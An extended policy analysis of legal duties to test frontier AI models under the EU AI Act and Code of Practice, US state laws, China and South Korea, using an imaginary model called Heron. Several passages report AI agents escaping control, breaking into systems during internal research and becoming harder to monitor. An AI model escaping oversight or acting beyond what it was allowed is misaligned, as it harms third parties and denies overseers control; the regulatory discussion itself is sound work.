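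Some transcripts contain dangerous information. If a helpful-only version of Heron correctly explains how to make a pathogen, the explanation is stored in the log and could end up in the Model Report if that transcript is randomly selected for inclusion. The Code allows companies to submit the report through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. Internally, the company should encrypt such transcripts, limit access to very few people, and record everyone who reads them. For a few of the worst cases, it may be better to destroy the transcript and keep only the question, the score and two experts' signed assessments. The company would lose some evidence, but it would no longer have to protect instructions for making a weapon for ten years.

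Personal data is less of a problem for most capability evaluations, because testers can invent the people and patient records in them. Human uplift trials and incident logs do contain real people's data, and EU data protection law generally forbids keeping such data for longer than its purpose requires. Other EU law overrides the Code's five-year rule for incident records where the two conflict. Companies can usually comply with both the Code and data protection law by replacing names with codes and deleting passages irrelevant to the risk. They should also tell trial participants at the start how long they will keep the results.

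Lawyers may worry more about lawsuits. A transcript that shows Heron breaking into a simulated hospital months before a real attack could be the most damaging document in a trial, so a company may be tempted to keep few records or to write them so cautiously that they are useless. The Code states that a serious incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this statement does not cover test logs.

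A lack of records is also a risk. A company that found a danger, strengthened its filter and tested it again can prove that it acted responsibly only with documents from the time. A policy of deleting logs shortly after each release will also look bad to a court or regulator. The main danger to public safety is that staff will stop writing candid assessments, so companies should protect employees who record doubts, and regulators should not treat every recorded doubt as proof of negligence.

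Cost is a weak objection to keeping raw logs, because storing them costs far less than producing them. Suppose each of Heron's 6,000 runs used 100 million tokens, the limit the UK AI Security Institute set on its simulated network. At about four bytes per token, the transcripts would fill 2.4 terabytes. Storing them for ten years would cost less than $6,000, assuming a price of two cents per gigabyte per month. Producing them would have cost $6 million at the earlier assumed price of $10 per million tokens.

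The staff time needed to write, check and update the descriptions is a bigger expense. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their Model Reports, to the extent that their size makes this necessary. Any signatory can refer to information it has already sent the AI Office instead of repeating it, and can cover several models in one report if its work on one can't be understood without the others.

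The old model snapshots needed for a rerun are expensive to keep. Under Commitment 6, a signatory must protect a model's weights against theft until it publishes or securely deletes them, so keeping a helpful-only Heron for ten years could mean guarding it for all ten. The burden should shrink with time, because the commitment no longer applies once anyone can download a more capable model.

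## How the European Commission checks compliance

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand a company's test records, examine the model, order the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. The AI Office does most of this work. Each step is harsher than the one before, but the Act does not require the Commission to take them one at a time.

### Conversations and requests for information

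The mildest step is a "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may open before it asks a provider for information, access to a model or corrective measures. In the duty's first year, the Office could not yet enforce anything and relied on informal contact. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes its approach in that period as very cooperative. His firm saw this at first hand because it represents model providers.

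The compulsory steps start with Article 91, under which the Commission can request the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can therefore check whether each question serves the stated purpose. The provider remains responsible for any mistakes its lawyers make when replying on its behalf.

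The AI Office might ask a signatory for the rest of the transcripts behind its Model Report. A non-signatory sends no Model Report, so the Office may know very little about that developer's testing before requesting information.

### The Commission's own tests

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. The office can check a provider's compliance this way if the answers to an Article 91 information request were insufficient. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, without first requesting information.

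The Act left the practical details to implementing rules, which the Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, 13 days before its powers took effect. The Act mentions access through programming interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is in use. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, which few independent testers have had.

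The Commission can also set a minimum speed for the connection, which matters for long tests. At 100 tokens a second, one run of 100 million tokens would take more than 11 days.

If necessary, the Commission can make the provider switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. This keeps the test questions secret, but the provider may then not notice if an agent under test starts attacking a third party's server, so the Commission would need good monitoring of its own.

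The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, because the best-known evaluators regularly work with the companies they would have to examine. Such a contract does not automatically exclude an evaluator, but the Commission would have to explain why it did not compromise their independence. The provider can object in writing to an expert who does not meet the criteria, but cannot veto the appointment.

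### Orders, interim measures and fines

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider take certain measures. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine, so the request is effectively binding.

Read literally, the article makes it easier for the Commission to take a model off the market than to order a better red-team test. Suppose the AI Office concludes from the documents that the red teaming of Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, was careless. The Commission can request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the paragraph granting this power does not mention Article 55. The Commission can request mitigation only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. To restrict, withdraw or recall Heron, however, it needs to show only that this is necessary and appropriate.

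If a developer offers during a structured dialogue to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding. It can also fine the developer for breaching Article 55 of the AI Act, because Article 101 covers infringements of all the Act's relevant provisions.

In urgent cases, the implementing rules let the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is prima facie evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission could then keep Heron off the market. This is the closest EU law comes to a veto over a release. A provider might challenge this power in court, because Article 101 provides only for implementing rules on "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model.

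The Commission can fine a provider only if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's substantive rules, fails to comply with a request for information, answers one misleadingly, ignores a requested measure or refuses access to its model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

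Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. This could be too short if the provider wants to disprove a finding with new tests, because the Code suggests 20 business days for an evaluation. The Commission can allow more time, but it can disregard anything that arrives late.

The provider can see the documents mentioned in the Commission's findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the rest of the file unredacted, and the Commission can withhold some documents even from them. The provider's own engineers may therefore see only part of the evidence. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

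### The first requests and what followed

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026. Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August and Mondaq to 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had said in an interview that the requests had gone out that week.

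A Commission spokesman quoted in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright, so the figure is weak evidence about safety enforcement. The safety questions went to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not say how many or which ones. She explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some providers.

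Euractiv's account of the safety questions covers four subjects:

- how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give external evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. It is unclear how far these questions covered the quality of the providers' own capability evaluations and red teaming, which are central to the evaluation duty.

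Sources also differ on whether companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a provider may decline to answer a "simple" request in the case of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. But the rules for models don't contain that exception. Under Article 91, the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. Replies were therefore compulsory despite the title. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not replying. Neither article requires this, so it is probably the Commission's practice.

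Virkkunen spoke about the requests at a summit in Dublin in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying Euronews, identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. On 9 November she told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first round and that the AI Office was analysing their replies. The Office had sent both companies more questions the previous Friday, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Uuk reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

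Virkkunen's reason for the second round was that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, although the companies had reported incidents. This was partly because the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing, and so could not report all of it. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

The answers arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. At that point neither company faced formal proceedings, a finding of infringement or a fine, and the Commission had announced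 none against any other provider under the rules for frontier models.

Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission might deal with the Act's exemption for research by treating the break-ins as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks during internal research. This seems a more promising case than one about late or missing incident reports, because Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks from a model's development and the Commission would not have to prove that a break-in was a "serious incident". It would still have to show that the duty to assess risks applied to the models involved.

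The decision is also political. US President Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that the investigations could increase tensions. The Commission both enforces the AI Act and conducts the EU's trade policy, so it may have reasons to delay a case that are unrelated to how well a developer tested its model.

### What signing the Code changes

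The Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that it will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the Code. The AI Office already has their Frameworks and Model Reports, so it can compare what they promised with what they did. When the Commission sets a fine, it must also take Code commitments into account, which presumably favours companies that kept them.

A company that has not signed the Code has to show that its own methods satisfy Article 55. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code and explains how, where they differ, the company's measures still meet the Act's requirements. The guidelines also warn non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about these companies.

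Suppose Heron's developer had not signed the Code and had used only its own testers. It might argue that a separate internal team that could delay the release and kept complete logs open to the AI Office provides as much assurance as outside evaluators would. Virkkunen seems unlikely to accept this argument. In Lisbon she described testing of very capable models by external experts as an obligation under the AI Act, although only the Code states it explicitly. If the Commission keeps to that view, a company that refuses to sign will avoid much of the Code's paperwork but will still have to accept outside testing, the Code's most intrusive demand.

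Signing does not protect a company from investigation, however. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that may soon face proceedings, are both signatories.

### The AI Office's experts, informants and staff

The scientific panel is the AI Office's main source of independent advice. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits it to 60 members, who serve two-year terms and may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, so a full panel can include at most 12 people from other countries, including the United States and Britain, where many leading evaluators work.

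The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model if a simple majority of its members agrees, which means 31 votes on a full panel. It can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of its members agree, though the AI Office may refuse. Members can start work on an alert at any time, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so the panel's strongest power may depend on unpaid work.

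Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has its full 60 members and that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, is the Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. Mätzler describes his role as supporting model testing and evaluation.

The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a confidential whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for checking tests, because staff can know about results that outsiders have no reason to ask about. If Heron's developer left 1,400 awkward runs out of its Model Report, for example, the engineer who ran them could report the omission.

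The European Commission says the Office has invited bids from contractors for technical work, including evaluations of the safety and security of AI agents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them.

In 2025 the Code's drafters called for the Office's safety unit to have 100 staff. The Commission reported at the time that the whole Office had more than 125, including lawyers, policy specialists and administrators, so the safety unit presumably had well under 100. It is unclear whether the unit has reached 100 since.

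### Judging tests without running them

A regulator can sometimes judge a test without repeating it. Medicines regulators rarely run clinical trials, but they examine the data and inspect the trial sites. The AI Office could find many faults in the same way, such as a four-day evaluation, an untested helpful-only version or many missing runs. Such evidence could be enough for a case against a careless company.

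Documents are much less useful for detecting under-elicitation. Suppose Heron's developer reports that the model solves 10% of a set of hacking tasks, when better scaffolding would have raised the score to 40%. The transcripts may show an honest, orderly test without revealing that a higher score was possible. Somebody has to build the better scaffolding and rerun the tasks to find that out.

If the developer's testers scored 10% and the AI Office's testers scored 40% with freely available software, the Office would have strong evidence that the developer had not met the state of the art. If both scored 10%, the developer could have done its job well, or the Office's testers could be no better than the developer's, so a matching score is reassuring only if the Office's testers are among the best in the field.

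Methods for testing frontier models change every few months, unlike the long-established trial methods that medicines regulators work with. Evaluators often hear of better techniques before they are published. An authority that only read companies' reports would tend to compare companies with one another, and so hold them only to industry best practice.

The AI Office can therefore enforce the clearest parts of the duty by reviewing documents, but it needs its own tests for close cases. The open letter that Uuk reports also calls for the EU to be able to verify evaluation results. The Office could run a few tests on tasks the developer had never seen instead of repeating every evaluation. This would give companies a reason to look hard for dangerous abilities, because the Commission might find what they had missed. Contractors could run most of these tests if the Office had enough experts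 of its own to choose the tasks and recognise a weak result.

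## What American, Chinese and South Korean law requires

No American law specifies how developers must test a frontier model. California and New York require large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk and what they found, and Illinois will also require an outside audit of whether they followed what they published. China prescribes a test with pass marks, but it mainly covers chatbot output. South Korea requires developers of the very largest models to assess their risks but does not specify how.

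The American and South Korean laws also cover fewer models than the EU's, while China's has no compute threshold. Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train, four times the EU threshold. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all set their thresholds at 10^26, so none of their laws cover Heron. The American states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so another 7 × 10^25 operations of such training would bring Heron under their laws.

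### California makes developers keep their promises

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, as a stricter version of the same law.

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. Most of its rules on risk assessment apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers have to publish only basic facts at release, such as the model's languages and intended uses. They must also report serious incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the law's penalty clause covers only large developers.

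*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

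This is much narrower than the Code's list of four risks, because it leaves out the manipulation of large populations and covers hacking only when the model works largely alone. In Heron's scenario, the criminal group's attack on the hospital company would not count under the cyberattack clause if the group directed every step. The attack might count if the group left the model running overnight, but only if the harm was large enough. SB 53 also excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form, so a developer has a legal reason to compare its model's answers with the results of an internet search.

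A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the developer approaches ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them
- its use of outside assessors
- the review it carries out before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house

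The duty to "comply with" its own framework makes a developer's testing promises legally binding in California. Suppose Heron's developer has grown large enough to qualify and trains a successor with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its framework promises 100 runs of a simulated network attack, on a helpful-only version, before every release. California does not require this test, but the developer would break the law if it released the model after only ten runs. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

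The developer must also publish a transparency report before or at release. The report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and other steps it took to follow its framework. In the example, the developer would have to disclose that it had fallen short, hide this in a vague summary, or lie. A materially false or misleading statement about compliance is a separate violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

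Outsiders reading a summary would struggle to discover the missing 90 runs, but employees might report them. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general that their employer has broken the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company.

SB 53 may encourage vague frameworks, because a developer can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. "We will conduct appropriate evaluations" is much harder to breach than "we will do 100 runs". The requirement to describe how thresholds are defined limits this a little, since a company that named no thresholds would have trouble showing that it had complied.

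Developers can also change their promises. After a material change to its framework, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could cut the number of runs from 100 to ten, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. A better rule would require the developer to publish the change before releasing a model under the weaker promise.

SB 53 deals with internal use more clearly than the EU's AI Act does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. A developer that had made no such assessment would have no summary to send, but it would have to explain why it had made none, because its framework must cover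 internal use.

The penalties are small for large developers. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of that revenue, and the EU's maximum fine is about 600 times as large. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so ten skipped tests might count as one violation or ten. Only the attorney general can sue. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry a large developer more than the penalty.

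### What New York dropped

The version of New York's RAISE Act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 is much weaker than the one the legislature first passed. The table compares the original text, from AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), with the amended text, from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | As first passed | As amended |
|---|---|---|
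| Main duties fall on | Developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Testing | Written protocol with a detailed testing procedure | Published framework that describes in detail how the developer handles thresholds and assessments |
| Release | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
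| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Available to the attorney general | Not provided for |

The original protocol had to describe how the developer tested whether the model could escape control and whether people could misuse it, modify it, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software. This requirement came close to a legal duty to draw out a model's full abilities. The ban on dangerous releases also implied a need for testing, because a developer could hardly judge whether a risk was unreasonable without it. The original definition of "deploy" included the developer's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation.

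The ban was open to reasonable objections. Nobody had defined an "unreasonable" risk in measurable terms, so a company might have learned where the limit lay only after an accident. The amendment also spares developers from writing two very different sets of documents for California and New York. But it removed the only rule that attached a direct legal consequence to a bad test result. Under either state's law, a developer can now report that its model has reached the most dangerous threshold in its own framework and release it anyway, if the framework allows it.

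New York's amended act requires almost the same framework and transparency report as California's SB 53. However, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while a Californian one describes how the developer "approaches" it. The difference could matter because a promise of "appropriate evaluations" would be harder to defend in New York.

Pozza, Scott and White point to a larger difference in incident reporting, for which New York allows 72 hours and California 15 days. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can make rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could probably demand more information about tests without a new law. However, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's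 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's act has no whistleblower protections. Without them, the state is less likely to hear about tests a company skipped.

An earlier draft of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, also required an annual independent audit. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill, but Illinois has since adopted a very similar clause.

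### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. It copies most of California's rules, including the compute and revenue thresholds, and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework starts a year later. Most large developers will already have one because California requires it.

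The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year for an "audit of compliance". The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large if that is later. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the section on frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not have to test a model or decide whether one is safe.

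If the developer of Heron's successor promised 100 runs, the auditor could count them in the logs. The auditor could also report no problems if the developer had promised and completed only five runs of a test that every model passes. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* classifies the law as a "testing requirement", which overstates what the auditor has to do.

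The audit can also come months after a release, while the Code's outside evaluators must test a model beforehand. But an auditor may find things those evaluators would miss, because it gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, and must examine whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority.

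To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions can make the auditor's work harder, and an auditor who could take few notes would have trouble defending a critical report against the developer's objections.

The auditor's pay must not depend on its findings, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have "a financial interest in the other". The law does not define this phrase. A shareholding clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a joint investment programme, such as the one between Anthropic and Accenture, would prevent Accenture from auditing Anthropic. The law expressly permits fees, so a small auditor could still depend on one large client.

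A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### California's voluntary verifiers

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws meant to produce better auditors. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to develop rules by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems and models. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods and independence (*SB 813*, 2026, chaptered text in GovBuddy, a database of legislation).

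An organisation must have "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The Code uses nearly the same words but also rules out financial dependence. California instead allows fees at reasonable market rates, provided they don't depend on the result, and requires the agency to consider whether financial relationships affect an organisation's judgement. California's law is clearer than the Code about whether an evaluator can accept payment.

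SB 813 does not require any developer to hire one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary. But if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. A company that expects lawsuits may therefore consider an audit worth paying for.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Neither law makes a weak test illegal, but together they could help developers find the auditors that Illinois requires. California's criteria are due on the same day that Illinois's audit duty begins, so developers will probably have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

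Virginia may follow. DLA Piper notes that a recent law, SB 384, directs state officials to study whether a similar system would work there.

### Washington's unfinished rules

The federal government briefly had its own reporting rule. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued guidance on red-team testing, companies had to report the results of any tests they had done on subjects such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The order therefore compelled disclosure more than testing, since companies that did few tests had few results to report. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

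Since then, much of the federal debate has been about stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, though, and states continued to pass them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after the order (PYMNTS, *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks*, 2026), and Illinois and California passed their new laws the following year.

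A national rule could replace parts of the state laws. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee independent verification organisations that large developers would have to hire for audits. As of September 2026, Congress had not passed a national law on testing frontier models, and the accord the White House reached with six technology companies that month is voluntary.

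The states have prepared for a federal law in different ways. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. California and New York also let their agencies accept an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident-reporting requirements. Illinois would let a federal rule replace its whole act, but only if that rule also required independent audits at least equivalent to its own. Congress could still override the Illinois act directly without meeting that condition.

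### China's fixed pass marks

China is the clearest example of a government that prescribes a numerical test. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm if its public service can shape public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most general-purpose chatbots, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. The Measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

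The numbers come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies use it to prepare the assessments they submit to the authorities. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services.

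The company builds its own banks of test questions and draws random samples from them.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

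The test in the last row prevents a company from passing by blocking every sensitive subject. A model that refused all questions about Chinese history would do well on the second test but fail the third. None of the American state laws has an equivalent rule against excessive refusals.

With fixed pass marks, a company knows before it applies what score it needs, and an official can check the arithmetic. Fixed marks also suit tests of content, because a grader can usually judge an answer by reading it. But the company writes the questions, so it could choose easy ones or train the model on them. Article 19 of the Measures lets the authorities inspect a service and demand explanations of its training data and algorithms.

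The same approach would be dangerous for catastrophic risks. A model can pass the content test while giving unacceptable answers to 10% of questions. If it gave useful weapons instructions at that rate, someone who asked ten times would probably get at least one useful answer, and for some harms even one is unacceptable.

Lowering the permitted failure rate would not solve the problem, because the test measures how a model responds under ordinary conditions. Two models that each refuse 98% of the forbidden questions would get the same score, even if one could break into a company network once somebody removed its refusals and the other could not write a working program. Only capability evaluations and open-ended red teaming could reveal the difference, and neither has a natural pass mark.

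Chinese developers may do such tests anyway, and the government's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework discusses weapons misuse and loss of control. But a pass under the numerical standard shows only that the company met a content standard, which has a partly political purpose. It is not evidence that the model is safe from weapons misuse or loss of control.

### South Korea's duty to assess risk

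South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 requires the operator of an AI system above a compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's lifecycle. The operator must also set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

South Korea's requirement looks much like Article 55(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, but it applies to far fewer models. The government's enforcement decree limits it to systems that reach a threshold of 10^26 operations, use the most advanced technology, and pose risks with a broad and serious effect on people's lives, safety or fundamental rights. When the South Korean act took effect, the ministry said that no model yet met all the conditions. Frontier models have improved a great deal since then, so that may no longer be true.

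The act does not mention red teaming or require outside evaluators. A developer could hardly assess a frontier model's risks without testing it, but could argue that a short evaluation was enough. The extra conditions also remove the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that a company knows in advance whether it is covered.

The sanction is also weak. The ministry can investigate and order a company to correct a violation, and a company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The order matters far more than the fine to a company that can afford 10^26 operations.

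### The laws compared

The table includes only binding duties, except where it names the EU's Code.

| Law | Threshold | Duty to test | Method prescribed | Outside check | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes, including adversarial testing | State of the art, with no fixed test | AI Office can test; the Code adds independent evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
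| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; over $500 million revenue for most duties | Only what the developer's framework promises | No | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Only what the developer's framework promises | No | None required | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Same as California | Only what the developer's framework promises | No | Annual audit of compliance | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
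| China, Interim Measures | Public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Yes, mainly for content | Question banks and pass marks in a recommended standard | Authorities review the assessment and can inspect | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations and two further conditions | Risk assessment, with no explicit duty to test | No | Ministry receives the results and can investigate | Corrective order, then a fine of up to 30 million won |

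## How the legal duty differs from voluntary practice

American state laws mostly hold developers to their own written promises, which developers were making before any law required them. In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised the White House that internal and external testers would examine their models before release. The commitments covered areas such as biological and cyber risks, but didn't specify a testing method, a minimum amount of testing or a penalty.

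In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, for example in biology, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic's post on the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026).

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks by February 2025 and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 12 companies that had such frameworks by March 2026, including Anthropic. If that count is complete, at least four of the 16 had not kept their promise, and no authority could penalise them for it.

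Having a policy did not guarantee that a company would act on its test results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. They reported that evaluations did not always lead to meaningful changes in company practice or release decisions. The institute also found that outside evaluators had limited access unless they already had a relationship with the company.

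### Much of the method is the same

The Code builds on these company policies, so a good voluntary testing programme can look much like a compliant one. METR's example framework for complying with the Code also draws on elements common to existing company policies. The Frontier Model Forum recommended involving specialists in each risk, as the Code does.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless judged that the Code "goes far beyond current industry practices". Both views can be right, because individual companies already used helpful-only versions, outside testers and capability thresholds, but probably few used all of them for every major risk. The Code makes the best practices of several companies a minimum for each signatory. For a company that already followed most of these practices, the main change is that somebody else can now check and enforce them.

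### Law and practice compared

| Point | Article 55 | The Code | Voluntary practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to test | Compulsory | Signatories test for at least four risks | Company chooses the risks |
| When | No date set | Lighter tests throughout, full assessment before release | Company sets the schedule |
| Time for testers | Not specified | 20 business days, as an example | Sometimes only days |
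| Model version | Not specified | Includes the version with the fewest safeguards, as appropriate | Varies, and companies often do not say |
| Outside evaluator | Not mentioned | Company chooses and explains its choice to the AI Office | Company chooses |
| Bad result | Provider must mitigate the risk | No release until the company judges the risk acceptable | Company decides |
| Who sees the details | AI Office, on request | AI Office, in the Model Report | Whoever the company chooses |
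| Who can change the rules | EU legislators | AI Office can organise a revision; companies can change their own risk tiers | Company |

Companies have a lot of freedom over which risks their voluntary policies cover. Williams and Freund note that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy removed radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explanation. As a signatory to the Code, Anthropic still has to assess all of these. It handles legal requirements in separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can narrow its voluntary policy without changing its legal duties.

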